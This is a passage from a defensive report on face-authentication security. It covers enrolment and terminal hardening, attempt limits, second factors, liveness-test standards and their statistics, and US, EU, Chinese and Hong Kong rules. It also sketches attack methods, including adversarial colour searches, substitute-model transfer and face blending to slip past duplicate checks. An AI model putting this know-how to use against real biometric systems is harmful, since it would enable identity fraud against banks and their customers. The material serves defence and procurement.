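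### Enrolment and the door terminal

An employer can prevent most of the enrolment attacks by supervising enrolment. A colleague who checks the new employee's badge and asks them to take off anything covering the face would stop the patches in UniID and FIBA. This takes a few minutes, once per person. It doesn't stop someone who attacks the system at the door later, or a supervisor who is helping the attacker. An employer should also check existing enrolment photographs, since most of the people in the UniID survey had enrolled unsupervised.

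The terminal beside the door also needs protection. *Identified and Authorized*, a study by Ciancaglini, Costoya and colleagues for the security company Trend Micro, examined four such devices in about 2020. On three of them, someone with access to the network or the device could register a new user, so an intruder could add their own face and would not need a calculated pattern. One device accepted a photograph shown on some phones, and another left its liveness setting unprotected.

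The products are old, and one maker fixed a flaw after hearing from the team, but the advice is still good. The employer should put the terminal where a guard or security camera can see it, cover its ports and any printed serial number, install updates, encrypt its traffic and keep it on a separate network that only approved machines can reach. These measures stop tampering and require nothing extra of employees, but they don't prevent attacks that work by showing something to the terminal's camera.

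### What a limit on attempts achieves

AdvColor's search for a colour that works under varied lighting took 24,315 queries on average. Suppose a bank allows five failed attempts per account. If that limit reset every day, an attacker using one account would need more than 13 years. Spreading the search over many accounts would use up 4,863 of them, which would cost roughly $78,000 at the earlier black-market price of about $16 per stolen identity. Even a moderately attentive bank would notice so many failed attempts.

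The attacker can avoid all this by searching on a substitute, such as another phone of the same model or software rented from the supplier. *Adv-TGD* (2026) builds impersonation images this way, on three substitute matchers, without access to the target.

The limit still helps, because an altered image that fools a substitute often fails on the real system. Xu and colleagues measured this with images that had fooled the substitute every time. (The labels in their table appear to be swapped, so the figures here follow their text.) Images made on SAFAS raised the share of fakes that CDCN accepted from 11% to 72%, while images made on CDCN raised the share that SAFAS accepted only from 15% to 17%. An attacker can't easily tell in advance whether their images will work on the real system, and each failed attempt gives the operator something to investigate.

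Limiting attempts to five doesn't remove the risk. AdvColor's most transferable colour succeeded 31.6% of the time on a second model. At that rate, at least one of five independent attempts would succeed about 85% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, but five would still help an attacker a lot if they had a good substitute for the target, and another phone of the same type is an almost perfect substitute.

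Injection weakens the limit further. An injected image doesn't need a colour that works under varied lighting. When Cao and colleagues dropped that requirement, the search took an average of 76 queries, and 97% of the images passed the whole pipeline. At five attempts per account, 76 queries use up only 16 accounts, or about $256 worth of stolen identities. The search assumes the app reveals the liveness check's answer, so a bank should report only that the attempt failed, without a reason or a score. It should also count attempts by device and network as well as by account.

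Attempt limits are among the cheapest controls, and some standards require them, so an operator has little excuse for not having them. Genuine users rarely notice a limit of five attempts, but someone whose appearance has changed may fail every time and needs a fallback at least as strong as the face check.

Raff and colleagues also suggest retraining the model regularly, perhaps every quarter, to stop attack patterns fitted to the old version from working. Retraining a matcher means computing new embeddings for everyone enrolled, so an operator that kept no enrolment pictures would have to ask its users to enrol again.

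### Second factors and limits on value

A badge, a passcode or a key stored on the customer's phone works even if the face models fail completely. Raff and colleagues describe such a requirement as setting a minimum on the effort an attack takes, provided the extra factor is harder to defeat than the model. It stops an outsider who has only a face, real or false, and prevents an attacker from trying one master face against all of a building's users. It does not stop an insider who lends out a badge or a thief who watched the owner type the passcode. It also gives genuine users one more thing to carry or remember.

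Second factors work less well when a customer opens an account, because the bank and the customer don't yet share a secret. The bank can send a code to the applicant's phone, but a fraudster will give their own number. The bank would have to rely on something the real person already has, such as a login with another institution, or ask the applicant to visit a branch. A visit stops injection but removes the convenience that led the bank to use face recognition.

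A cheaper approach is to let people open accounts easily but restrict what they can do with them. If a new account can send only small sums until its owner passes a stronger check, a fraudulent account is worth less. With the invented figures used earlier, cutting its value from $1,000 to $100 reduces the profit on an ordinary face swap from $184 to $4 per attempt, and makes the calculated pattern lose money even over 500 attempts. Honest customers notice the limit only when they want to move a large amount. Criminals may still use such accounts to receive money, so the limits have to cover incoming payments too.

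### Human review and monitoring across accounts

People are good at noticing things that models ignore, such as strange glasses, a purple face or the edge of a sheet of paper. A person noticed the mismatch that exposed the ABN AMRO fraud. But reviewers can't see a change of a few units per pixel, and they may not recognise a good deepfake. If a bank used the winning detector from the 2025 challenge and a person spent two minutes on each flagged customer, a million checks would require about 1,160 hours of review, and 34,700 honest people would have to wait. It makes more sense to review only applications that look suspicious for several reasons.

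Monitoring across accounts is the main defence against an attacker who tries the same input once on each of 1,000 accounts. A bank can look for shared devices, repeated faces and the same background in different people's selfies. Monitoring can't stop the first attempt, and it misses an attacker who targets one victim carefully.

Searching for repeated faces is harder when the fraudster blends their own face with each victim's. Suppose the fraudster's embedding is (1, 0, 0) and two victims' are (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The halfway blends, (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), score 0.5 against each other. At a threshold of 0.60, a search for duplicates misses them, although each blend matches its victim at 0.71. A bank could search at a lower threshold and act only when a whole group of applications resemble one another. Among a million customers, a group of forty is much less likely to occur by chance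 than a single resemblance. Relatives will sometimes trigger such an alarm, so it should lead to a review rather than an automatic refusal.

### Defences for the phone, the bank and the door

A phone maker controls the camera, so it should put depth and infrared sensors first, backed by a strict attempt limit and a passcode. The remaining risk is an attacker who perfects a pattern on an identical phone before trying it on the stolen one, where the attempt limit would hardly help. The maker should therefore hire testers to attack the phone, giving them a handset, details of its defences and months to work. If they find a reusable pattern, adversarial training may be worth its drawbacks, and a software update can deliver the new model. A maker that won't pay for good sensors or a strong liveness check should let face recognition unlock the screen but require a passcode or fingerprint for payments.

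The bank can't choose the customer's camera, so it should start with measures that make injection harder: device attestation, signed pictures where phones support them, and a light or movement challenge set by the server. It also has to check the identity document against an official record where it can, because a blended portrait on the document defeats even a perfect selfie check. Low limits on new accounts and monitoring across applications will catch or discourage some of the fraud that gets past these checks. The bank should add a detector of adversarial images only after these measures, and set it so that it doesn't flag more honest customers than reviewers can handle.

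Requiring a badge as well as a face would protect the office door more than any improvement to the model. The employer should also add supervised enrolment, a secured terminal, an alarm after repeated failures and a second camera that records the person at the door. Together these measures cost little and inconvenience almost nobody. An intruder with a stolen badge and a good mask might still get in, as might anyone who follows an employee through. If that risk is unacceptable, the employer needs a guard or a door that admits one person at a time, because a more robust matcher would not stop either kind of intruder.

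## How liveness checks are tested and what the tests leave out

A bank or an employer that buys a liveness check rarely has the means to test it against attacks, so it relies on a laboratory's report. Many of these reports follow ISO/IEC 30107-3, an international standard for testing how well a product detects presentation attacks. A good result is evidence that the product resists the prints, screens and masks the laboratory tried, but much weaker evidence that it resists an attacker who studies the product and searches for an input the laboratory didn't try.

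### A test under ISO/IEC 30107-3

The standard for testing liveness checks is the testing and reporting part of ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023). The laboratory first chooses which kinds of attack object to build. A kind, or "species", is a set of objects made the same way but showing different people. Paper prints of 15 people would be one kind, and silicone masks of the same people another. Testers present the objects to the camera repeatedly and count how often the product accepts them as live. They also have genuine users try the product, because a check could stop every attack simply by rejecting everyone.

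The laboratory reports the APCER for each kind of attack separately, since an average can hide a serious weakness. ISO/IEC gives an example in which two systems are each tested 100 times against each of ten kinds of attack. System 1 stops every attack of nine kinds but none of the tenth, so it stops 90% overall. System 2 stops 85% of each kind. An attacker who discovers the tenth kind can get past System 1 every time, so despite its higher average, System 1 is the better choice only if the operator can block that kind of attack in some other way.

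A laboratory can test the liveness check alone or the full system. In a full-system test, an attack succeeds only if it passes the liveness check and the product matches it to the victim. *ISO PAD and FIDO Testing Comparison 2022* (2022), from the commercial test laboratory iBeta, calls the rate of such successes the impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR). For a good photograph, the IAPAR should be close to the APCER, the error rate for the liveness check alone, but for a crude mask it may be much lower.

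ISO 30107-3 explains how to measure these rates but sets no pass mark. Biometric Update quotes a speaker named Allgrove saying the same of biometric testing standards in general. Laboratories and certification programmes therefore set their own limits, and usually group attacks by the effort they take. The lowest level covers prints and screen replays, the next covers masks and cut-out photographs, and the highest covers expensive objects such as hyper-realistic masks. A buyer learns very little from a supplier's claim of "ISO 30107-3 compliance" unless the supplier also gives the level and the results.

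### FIDO certification

In 2024 the FIDO Alliance added a programme for products that compare a selfie with the photograph on an identity document, as a bank does when someone opens an account. It requires an accredited laboratory to test the full system with 15 people and 14 kinds of attack, six from Level A and eight from the harder Level B. The product may accept at most 7% of attacks of any one kind and 4% over all kinds. A product that accepted half the attacks of one kind and none of the others would average only 3.6%, but it would fail the 7% limit.

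These limits are stricter than in 2018, when FIDO's limit was 20% for most kinds of attack and 50% for the rest. Even 7% would be risky for a bank that allows five attempts, since at least one of five independent attempts would succeed about 30% of the time. Certified products may do much better than the limit, though. The FIDO Alliance's (2024) certificate for iProov's Dynamic Liveness lists an IAPAR of 0.00%.

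A higher FIDO level doesn't mean a stronger liveness check. Level 2 of the face verification programme limits false acceptances of strangers to 1 in 3,000, compared with 1 in 100 at Level 1, but both levels set the same limits on accepted attacks. A bank worried about spoofing should therefore check the certificate's IAPAR, the rate at which attacks were accepted, before its level.

The buyer should also check that it is running the product the laboratory tested. The supplier chooses the match threshold, which stays fixed during the test. An operator that later loosens it may get different results. Certificates can also remain valid for years after the test. The laboratory evaluated iProov's product in June 2024, and the certificate runs until January 2028.

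FIDO's tests of phones and similar devices also can't show whether an attacker could gradually shift the stored face towards their own, as Lovisotto and colleagues did in simulation. If a product updates the stored face after successful logins, the laboratory lets it adapt to genuine users, then turns updating off before measuring the matcher's error rates, which makes the measurements consistent.

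FIDO added deepfake videos to its attack levels in 2023, but its certification criteria set no limit for injected video. Paul Heim, FIDO's director of certification, told Biometric Update that the requirements were a balancing act and had to be feasible for vendors. That is reasonable for a programme that wants many companies to take part, but it makes it unlikely that testers will mount a long, open-ended attack on each product.

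### The 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally

Certificates mostly show which products passed. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS)'s 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally gave a better view of the market because it also covered products that did badly. Its liveness track tested 18 systems at the Maryland Test Facility. According to Paravision (2026), one of the suppliers, the test involved 645 volunteers and three classes of attack similar to the levels above.

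The facility published its results in 2026 under aliases such as PAD-P9, and some suppliers then revealed which system was theirs. Companies with poor results had little reason to identify themselves, so the named results are skewed toward better performers.

Twelve of the systems were "passive" and six were "active". Passive systems usually judge a picture without asking the user to do anything, while active ones often ask for a movement. *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026), a supplier's press release, describes an active entry that requires no gestures. DHS also tested the two groups differently, which matters more for interpreting the results. The passive systems processed pictures that the facility had already collected, while the active systems had to handle the whole process with people in front of the phone.

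Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that only one of the 12 passive systems met the limit on accepted attacks. Three of the six active systems did. These are the results of the three strongest systems whose makers came forward:

| System | Attacks accepted | Genuine users rejected | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paravision, passive | 1.7% | Under 0.5% | 2.3 seconds of processing |
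| Idemia, active | 3.3% | 4.8% | 23 seconds for the whole check |
| Identy.io, active | 0% | 3.4% on Android, about 6% on iPhones | Under 20 seconds for the whole check |

Paravision and Idemia met every minimum requirement. Identy.io's system accepted no attacks, but its results on iPhones pushed it over the 5% limit on rejected genuine users. For many banks that would be a good trade-off, since one extra rejection per 100 customers costs little compared with a fraudulent account.

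Paravision advertises its system as about ten times faster than the best active one and better at stopping attacks. The speed comparison is misleading because Paravision's 2.3-second figure excludes the time a customer spends taking the picture. Its system is better at stopping attacks than Idemia's, but not better than Identy.io's.

The published attack rates are also worst-case figures. Incode, another supplier, explains that each system's figure is its rate on the worst subtype within the worst class of attack. A system that accepted 13% of one subtype and stopped everything else would be listed at 13%. This is a sensible way to report security, since an attacker can choose the subtype that works best, but the rates don't estimate how often a typical attack succeeds.

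A liveness check that stops difficult attacks may still miss easy ones. Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR's biometric PAD track* reports that Aware's passive system stopped every attack in the most expensive class. The system still failed to meet the overall limit, so it must have accepted too many of the simpler attacks. A buyer should ask for results for every class of attack.

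### How results change from one test to the next

Before the Rally, DHS ran a similar evaluation called the Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that testers made more than 1,200 presentation attacks. It says two of six active systems and two of 15 passive systems stopped them all. One system accepted 88% of prints and screen images, although the median was 2%.

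The active systems rejected between 3.5% and 58.6% of genuine attempts, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation*, and none met DHS's 3% limit. Error rates averaged 9% for people aged 18 to 45 and 20% for older people. An operator that judged systems only by how many attacks they accepted could buy one that many of its older customers would struggle to use.

Idemia announced that its system had caught every attack in the earlier evaluation, but its system in the Rally accepted 3.3% of attacks of the worst subtype. Incode's passive system had the second-lowest rate of accepted attacks among the Rally's 12 passive systems. By Paravision's account, that rate was about eight times Paravision's own 1.7%, or roughly 14%. But two or three months later, Incode passed iBeta's highest level without accepting any attacks.

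Incode credits improvements to its models, and it may well be right, but the two tests also used different attacks and testers. Nobody outside the company can separate these effects. ISO/IEC warns that another laboratory may be unable to reproduce an error rate, because the result depends partly on the tester's experience and resources.

Liveness checks seem to have improved. When NIST tested software against nine types of attack in 2023, some algorithms could detect two or three types, but none detected all nine. The later DHS results show that a few products can stop a broad set of familiar attacks, but most of the systems in the Rally still couldn't do so to the required standard.

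### What no successes in 150 attempts proves

Suppose that a laboratory presents one kind of print 150 times and the product rejects it every time. If the true chance of acceptance is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no successes in n attempts is

(1 − p)^n.

The highest rate that is still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

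p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

For 150 attempts this gives 1.98%. The test is therefore compatible with a product that accepts one print in 50, and a fraudster who made 1,000 attempts at that rate would succeed about 20 times. The approximation 3/n is the same "rule of 3" that an operator can use when checking a sample of past decisions for attacks. FIDO works with 80% confidence when it calculates error rates for the matcher, which gives a lower limit from the same data:

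| Attempts without a success | Highest compatible rate at 95% confidence | At 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 18.1% | 10.2% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 2.6% |
| 150 | 2.0% | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.16% |

To show that a product accepts fewer than one print in a million, a laboratory would need about three million attempts without a success. Software can run that many comparisons on stored photographs to test a matcher, but testing a liveness check this way is impractical because a person has to hold up each print.

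Real attempts aren't independent either. If the 150 attempts consist of ten with each of 15 people's photographs, and the product treats all ten prints of the same person alike, the laboratory has in effect made only 15 attempts, and the true rate could be as high as 18%. The real uncertainty probably lies between the two figures, so adding people and separately made objects is usually more useful than repeating the same presentation.

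Small samples also make rankings unreliable. The Rally's rates of 1.7% and 3.3% would fit one and two successes in 60 attempts, although the suppliers' announcements don't state how many attempts were made. If there were 60, the true rate could be as high as 4.9% for the system that scored 0%, and about 8% for the one that scored 1.7%. The three leading systems might then be equally good against these attacks.

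### An attacker who adapts

The calculation above covers only more attempts of the same kind. ISO/IEC states that testers can't assume that error rates for one set of attack objects apply to another. It estimates that current materials allow tens of thousands of kinds of fake fingerprint, and that a proper statistical analysis would take hundreds of thousands of presentations. Face recognition tests have a similar problem, since an attacker can vary the print, the light, the mask and any pattern on it.

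A laboratory can find no successful attack on a product that an attacker could still fool reliably. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that one in every 1,000 possible designs for a pair of patterned glasses fools a certain product every time. A laboratory that tries 150 designs at random has an 86% chance of finding none that works. An attacker who tries 5,000 designs on a copy of the product has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one, and can then use that design to fool the deployed product on the first attempt.

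The laboratory's result would be correct for the average design, since almost all designs fail, but the attacker uses the best one. An attacker who can calculate which changes raise the score needs far fewer trials to find it than this random search does. Testing more designs at random therefore doesn't solve the problem unless the laboratory also searches for the ones that work.

### Testing for injected video

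ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers only presentation attacks, which take place at the camera. A product can therefore pass every level and still accept false video injected after the camera. In its press release, Identy.io calls injection the fast-growing threat and says its product prevents it. The company's result in the Rally doesn't support the claim that its product prevents injection, because the liveness track measured presentation attacks.

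European standards bodies addressed this gap in 2024 with CEN/TS 18099, a technical specification for evaluating how well a product detects injection. It separates the injection method, such as a virtual camera or an altered app, from the injected material, such as a face swap or an old recording. Testers have to examine both, because a product may detect a crude face swap but accept a better one injected the same way, or may block one method but miss another. With five methods and six kinds of material, there are already 30 combinations to try. The tests of age checks on adult websites found that every provider accepted at least one combination.

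Percentages also mean less in injection tests than in tests with prints. A print may succeed or fail with small changes in the light, but a software attack that works once will often work every time until the supplier fixes the flaw. Two hundred failed injections by one method are weak evidence of security if the tester never looked for a second method. The useful facts in a report are which methods the testers tried, how much time and skill they had, and whether any method still worked.

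iProov (2025) announced that an accredited laboratory had tested its product against CEN/TS 18099, and that it was the first and only vendor to meet the biometric requirements in new US guidelines. The test is a useful addition to its FIDO certificate, but the claim to be the only one comes from the company itself. ISO and IEC were still drafting an international standard on the subject, ISO/IEC 25456, in 2025. A supplier that cites it should therefore state which draft or edition the laboratory used.

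### Whether the standards cover calculated patterns

ISO/IEC defines a presentation attack as any presentation to the capture system that aims to interfere with how the system works. Wearing glasses with a calculated pattern in front of the camera clearly fits this definition, and so does presenting a printed face under calculated light. ISO/IEC 30107-3 therefore covers adversarial spoofing at the office door. It does not cover the same calculated change in an injected file, which falls under CEN/TS 18099.

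A laboratory doesn't have to try an attack just because it is in scope. The standard's scope and definitions do not mention patterns calculated against a model. The closest entries in its contents are a clause on synthesised samples with abnormal characteristics and another on iterative testing to find effective attack objects. FIDO's record of changes to its requirements mentions deepfake videos but not calculated patterns. An operator should assume that a standard test report does not cover adversarial spoofing unless the report describes such an attack.

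The standard also leaves some room for a more demanding test. It discusses Common Criteria, an international framework for certifying the security of IT products, in which evaluators look for weaknesses and rate how much knowledge, skill and equipment an attack requires. That approach suits adversarial spoofing better than testing with a fixed set of objects. If testers break a product, the buyer learns how difficult the attack was, which a percentage alone doesn't show.

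### What an adaptive test would add and cost

In an adaptive test, the testers know how the product's defences work and can change their attack after each result. They would start with plain prints and masks designed without calculation, as a baseline for measuring how much calculation contributes. They would then search for better inputs on a copy of the product with no limit on attempts, make the most promising ones, and try them on fresh devices with the normal attempt limits. The report would give the success rate of the best attack, the number of people it worked for, and the effort needed to find it.

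Searching for an attack is much faster with a copy of the model. AdvColor's 24,315 queries would take about seven hours on a computer at one second each, but more than 400 hours in front of a real camera at one minute each. A supplier may be reluctant to hand over its models, but a laboratory can work under a confidentiality agreement. The laboratory can also repeat the search on a public substitute to see how well an outsider would do.

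Most of the expense of an adaptive test would be skilled labor. A hypothetical fixed test with 14 kinds of attack and 150 one-minute presentations of each would take 35 hours, plus the time to make the objects. An adaptive test might occupy two specialists for three months. At a hypothetical rate of $15,000 per person per month, their work would cost $90,000. That would be a lot for an employer securing one door, but a supplier with 50 customers could recover it by charging each $1,800.

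An adaptive test also has drawbacks as a basis for certification. A talented team may break a product that another team would have passed, so suppliers could reasonably complain that the results aren't comparable. And if the testers find nothing in three months, a better attack may still exist. A fixed test is cheaper and is the same for every product, so it's useful for excluding weak products. It seems sensible to require the fixed test from every supplier and to pay for the adaptive one where a reusable attack would do the most damage, such as on a popular phone or in a software kit that many banks share.

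Liveness checks need retesting after each software update, because a new model may close one weakness and open another. Repeating the whole search for attacks every time would be excessive, so the supplier can keep the attack objects and files that came closest to succeeding and run them against each new version, which takes perhaps a day or two. It can then commission a new search once a year or when it replaces the model.

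## What standards and laws require of operators

Few rules require an operator or its supplier to test for adversarial spoofing. Of the main texts in the United States, the European Union, China and Hong Kong, only the EU's AI Act names adversarial examples, and the article that does so probably doesn't apply to ordinary face authentication. The US guidelines are more useful because they don't allow a face to be the only proof of identity at login, and they require some protection against injected video.

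### Logging in to a US government service

The most detailed rules are in NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63-4, 2025). They set minimum requirements for federal information systems other than national security systems, and private organisations can follow them voluntarily. The base volume covers risk management, volume A covers identity proofing (establishing who a new user is), and volume B covers later logins. Many of the provisions on spoofing are recommendations, marked "SHOULD", rather than requirements, marked "SHALL".

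In volume B, Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues (2025) allow only limited use of biometrics. Their reasons include that the false match rate (FMR) doesn't account for active impersonation and that a face isn't a secret, since anyone can photograph it. They therefore require the user to also have a physical authenticator, such as a phone or security key that holds a cryptographic key. The operator must also offer a way to log in without biometrics.

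This requirement protects much less against someone who has stolen the phone that serves as the authenticator, because the face may then be the only remaining barrier. Volume B requires the user to present their face once to unlock the phone and again to log in, but a pattern that works the first time will probably work again.

The two volumes set different limits for the face check itself:

| | Logging in (volume B) | Remote identity proofing (volume A) |
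|---|---|---|
| False match rate | At most 1 in 10,000 for every demographic group: required | At most 1 in 10,000, with no group more than 25% worse than the overall rate: required |
| False non-match rate | Under 5%: recommended | At most 1%: required |
| Liveness check | Required | Required |
| Attacks accepted as the victim (IAPAR) | Under 7%: recommended | Under 7%: required |
| Evidence that a real camera took the picture | Mostly recommended, but required in part if a server compares the faces | Required |

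The FMR limits apply only to zero-effort impostors, but the rule about demographic groups still makes impersonation harder. If the overall rate is 1 in 10,000, volume A limits each group's rate to 1 in 8,000. The rate for older Nigerian women in NIST's demographic example was more than 100 times that limit. However, volume A calls for results by sex, age and skin tone, so a test could miss differences between countries.

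Volume B's limits on attempts are surprisingly loose. A system with a compliant liveness check may allow ten consecutive failures. After that it must impose a delay of at least 30 seconds before each further attempt, and after 100 failures it must disable the face check. If an attack succeeds 7% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.93^10, or about 52%, in ten attempts,

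and more than 99.9% in 100. The delays would add only about 45 minutes. The attacker would still need the physical authenticator, but an agency has good reason to use the lower limits that volume B permits.

Volume B doesn't cover entry to buildings, including through the office door. It allows systems to update the stored face from later logins, but requires a time limit on these updates. Its section on biometrics doesn't require systems to check whether the updates are moving the stored face towards somebody else's, which is how Lovisotto and colleagues detected poisoning.

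### Opening an account under volume A

Volume A is closer to what a bank does when someone applies remotely, although private banks don't have to follow it. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) require the organisation that checks the applicant's identity to look for signs of a virtual camera, an emulated device or a modified phone, and to analyse every submitted image or video for signs of manipulation. The guidelines only recommend device attestation, perhaps because many genuine applicants would fail it.

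These duties cover adversarial spoofing by implication, since a calculated change to a selfie is a form of manipulation. But the service only has to test its detection software against "available attack artifacts", so it could probably comply by using ready-made deepfakes. It must document which kinds of artifact it used and how many the software missed, and give this information on request to the organisations that rely on its checks. A bank or agency that buys the service should ask for it, because a list without any calculated changes to images would show that the service had not tested against them.

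Independent laboratories must also test the matching and attack-detection algorithms periodically, and the service must publish the results, at least in summary. This should help buyers identify products that did badly.

The rules for identity documents leave a larger gap. They allow document-checking software to accept up to 10% of forged documents, even though this software may be the main obstacle to blended portraits like those in the Hong Kong frauds.

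When people enrol in person, volume A requires staff to check their faces for materials that don't belong there. An employer could adopt the same rule when supervising enrolment for the office door.

### Threat assessments and certification

NIST also requires organisations to track new threats and regularly assess their defences against them. Biometric Update's *ATARC publishes implementation guide for NIST SP 800-63-4* describes a mandatory, documented assessment of how well the chosen controls resist threats. In effect, a federal agency has to write a threat model. Adversarial spoofing is well enough documented that leaving it out would be hard to justify, although these provisions don't name it.

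According to the base volume, anyone who supplies AI for an identity system must disclose how they trained it, how often they update it and the results of all completed tests. A supplier that fails an adaptive test would therefore have to tell its customers, but it would have nothing to disclose if it never commissioned one. The rule is still valuable, but it would work better if buyers also asked which tests the supplier had chosen not to run.

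The Kantara Initiative, an industry body, certifies services against NIST's guidelines. It published its criteria for volume A in March 2026 and those for volume B and the base volume later in the year, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*. The criteria turn NIST's text, including the new provisions on injection, into points that an assessor can check. They bind only organisations that seek certification, and they cover adversarial spoofing only as far as the guidelines do.

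Kantara certificates issued under the previous revision stay valid, and holders can wait until their next three-yearly assessment to switch to the new one. A service could advertise Kantara certification until about 2029 without being assessed under the new injection rules, so buyers need to ask which revision a certificate covers.

### The US Treasury's alert on deepfakes

In November 2024 FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes unit, issued an alert about deepfake fraud against financial institutions (FinCEN, 2024). It had seen more reports of suspected deepfakes since 2023, particularly forged identity documents used to get around identity checks (regreport.info, *Reports of suspected fraud using deepfake media*, 2024). The alert describes typical schemes and warning signs, and reminds institutions of their existing duty under the Bank Secrecy Act to report suspicious activity (NASCUS,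 *FinCEN Alert on Fraud Schemes Involving Deepfake Media Targeting Financial Institutions*, 2024).

FinCEN wants banks to include the term "FIN-2024-DEEPFAKEFRAUD" in suspicious activity reports about deepfake fraud so that it can find them. Kennedy (2024), in *FinCEN Warns Financial Institutions of Rising Threat of Deepfake Fraud*, calls this a requirement, while Compliance Alliance's *Detecting Digital Deception* calls it a request. It seems more likely to be a request, because FinCEN's alert explains existing duties and the legal duty to report comes from the Bank Secrecy Act.

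The alert concerns media made with generative AI, so it doesn't directly cover a genuine photograph with calculated changes or a pair of patterned glasses. A bank would still have to report the fraud if it met the Act's conditions. But the bank might label the case a deepfake, and the Treasury then couldn't tell from its count whether criminals had started using adversarial patterns.

### The EU's AI Act

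Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders who exploit a system's weaknesses to change its outputs. Where appropriate, this includes measures against adversarial examples (inputs designed to cause a model to make mistakes) and against tampering with training data or pre-trained components. The article thus covers adversarial spoofing and planted backdoors. The duty falls mainly on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, rather than on the bank or employer that uses it.

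The EU AI Act does not classify one-to-one face authentication as high-risk in itself. Its list of high-risk uses includes remote biometric identification but excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be. This exclusion covers phone unlocking and comparing an applicant's selfie with an identity document.

The classification of an office door is less clear if it has no badge reader and compares each face with those of all employees. The Act defines remote biometric identification as identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance. Someone who walks up to a door and looks into its camera is actively involved, and the Act's introductory text gives security access to premises as a reason to exclude a system. The door is therefore probably not high-risk either, though a camera that identifies everyone walking along a corridor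 might be.

The exclusion for systems that only confirm a claimed identity doesn't cover a bank's search of applicants' selfies for repeated faces. The search may still fall outside the high-risk list because applicants knowingly submit their pictures, but a bank would be wise to get legal advice before assuming so.

Even high-risk systems don't have to comply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Until then, the article is mainly useful to buyers of face authentication as ready-made contract language.

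### China's duty to offer another method

China's internet regulator and Ministry of Public Security issued measures on the security of face recognition that took effect on 1 June 2025. They apply to organisations that use the technology to process people's faces in China, except for research and algorithm training. An organisation may not make face recognition the only way to verify identity if another method would achieve the same purpose. It must offer a reasonable and convenient alternative to anyone who refuses a face check, unless other national rules provide otherwise.

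The measures also require protections such as encryption, access control and intrusion detection, and organisations must register with the authorities once they hold face data on 100,000 people. They don't mention adversarial examples or set an error rate for liveness checks. The general security duties might implicitly cover attacks on the model, but the measures mainly protect people's choice and their data.

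A right to choose another method differs from a second factor. An attacker must defeat both a face check and a badge if the door requires both, but only the weaker one if the door accepts either. Suppose an impostor has a 2% chance of passing a face check and a 10% chance of talking a receptionist into opening the door. Offering the receptionist as an alternative raises the impostor's best chance to 10%. The employer can comply without this loss of security by offering an alternative at least as strong as the face check, such as a badge with a PIN.

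### Hong Kong's deepfake tests

Hong Kong's banking regulator, the HKMA, lets banks test generative AI in a supervised sandbox. In October 2025, it selected 27 projects from 20 banks and 14 technology partners for the second round (HKMA, 2025). A year later, it announced that technical testing had ended with positive results, as 卢 (2026) reports in *香港金管局出台AI监管框架 推动银行业负责任运用AI*.

Ping An Digital Bank reported the best-known figure, an accuracy of over 96% for software that checks selfies for signs of forgery, in a press release carried by LiveNews.co.nz, *Ping An Digital Bank Completes HKMA’s Second GenA.I. Sandbox Cohort* (2026). *Hong Kong banks test AI deepfake detection in HKMA sandbox* (Liang, 2026) also attributes the figure to the bank, not the regulator. HSBC tested deepfake detection too, but now財經's *滙豐香港成功試驗兩項針對客戶體驗及防騙能力用例* gives no accuracy figure.

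An accuracy of 96% means little without separate error rates for real and forged selfies. If a bank receives a million selfies and ten are forged, a detector that approves everything is 99.999% accurate. A detector that wrongly flags 4% of genuine selfies would stop about 40,000 honest applicants. Ping An's release gives neither error rate and doesn't list the attacks the company tested. Researchers at another Ping An company helped develop AdvColor, so the group knows about calculated attacks, but the release doesn't mention them.

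OneConnect, the Ping An company that supplied the technology, claims a detection rate of more than 99% for its platform in general, according to 千龙网's *金融壹账通携手平安数字银行完成香港金管局GenA.I.沙盒测试，以“AI对抗AI”提升反深度伪造能力* (2026). The company also reports more than 90 million checks in mainland China and more than 20,000 blocked attacks, or roughly one blocked attack per 4,500 checks. Published figures that indicate how common attacks on such systems are are rare, but this one excludes attacks that got through, and one attack may have involved many checks. It also doesn't separate calculated images from ordinary face swaps, so a bank shouldn't use it as the attack rate when deciding whether to pay for a robust model.

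When the tests ended, the regulator also published a framework for banks' use of AI. Its three themes are accountability, resilience and trust (Compliance Week, *Hong Kong regulator sets accountability, resilience, trust rules for bank AI*, 2026). Resilience could include resistance to adversarial inputs, but such a broad theme covers adversarial spoofing only by implication.

### Which deployments the rules cover

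| Rule | Phone unlocking | Opening a bank account remotely | Office door | Adversarial spoofing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US guidelines on logins | Only where the phone also logs in to a covered service | Covers later logins; voluntary for private banks | Excluded | By implication |
| US guidelines on identity proofing | No | Voluntary for private banks | No | By implication |
| US Treasury alert | No | Yes, for reporting fraud | No | Not directly |
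| EU AI Act, Article 15 | No | No, for a one-to-one check | Probably not | By name |
| China's measures | Unclear, but phones already offer a passcode | Yes | Yes | At most by implication |
| Hong Kong's framework | No | Yes | No | By implication |

Phone makers have the strongest reason to use a robust model, but these standards and laws require the least of them. Buyers and independent testers therefore matter more for phones than regulators do.

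### Naming adversarial attacks in contracts and certificates

A certification scheme or a large buyer could explicitly require suppliers to test their systems against adversarial spoofing. EU lawmakers evidently thought such attacks important enough to name in Article 15. An explicit requirement would also close the gap in the US guidelines, which a supplier can probably meet without testing any images computed to fool the system.

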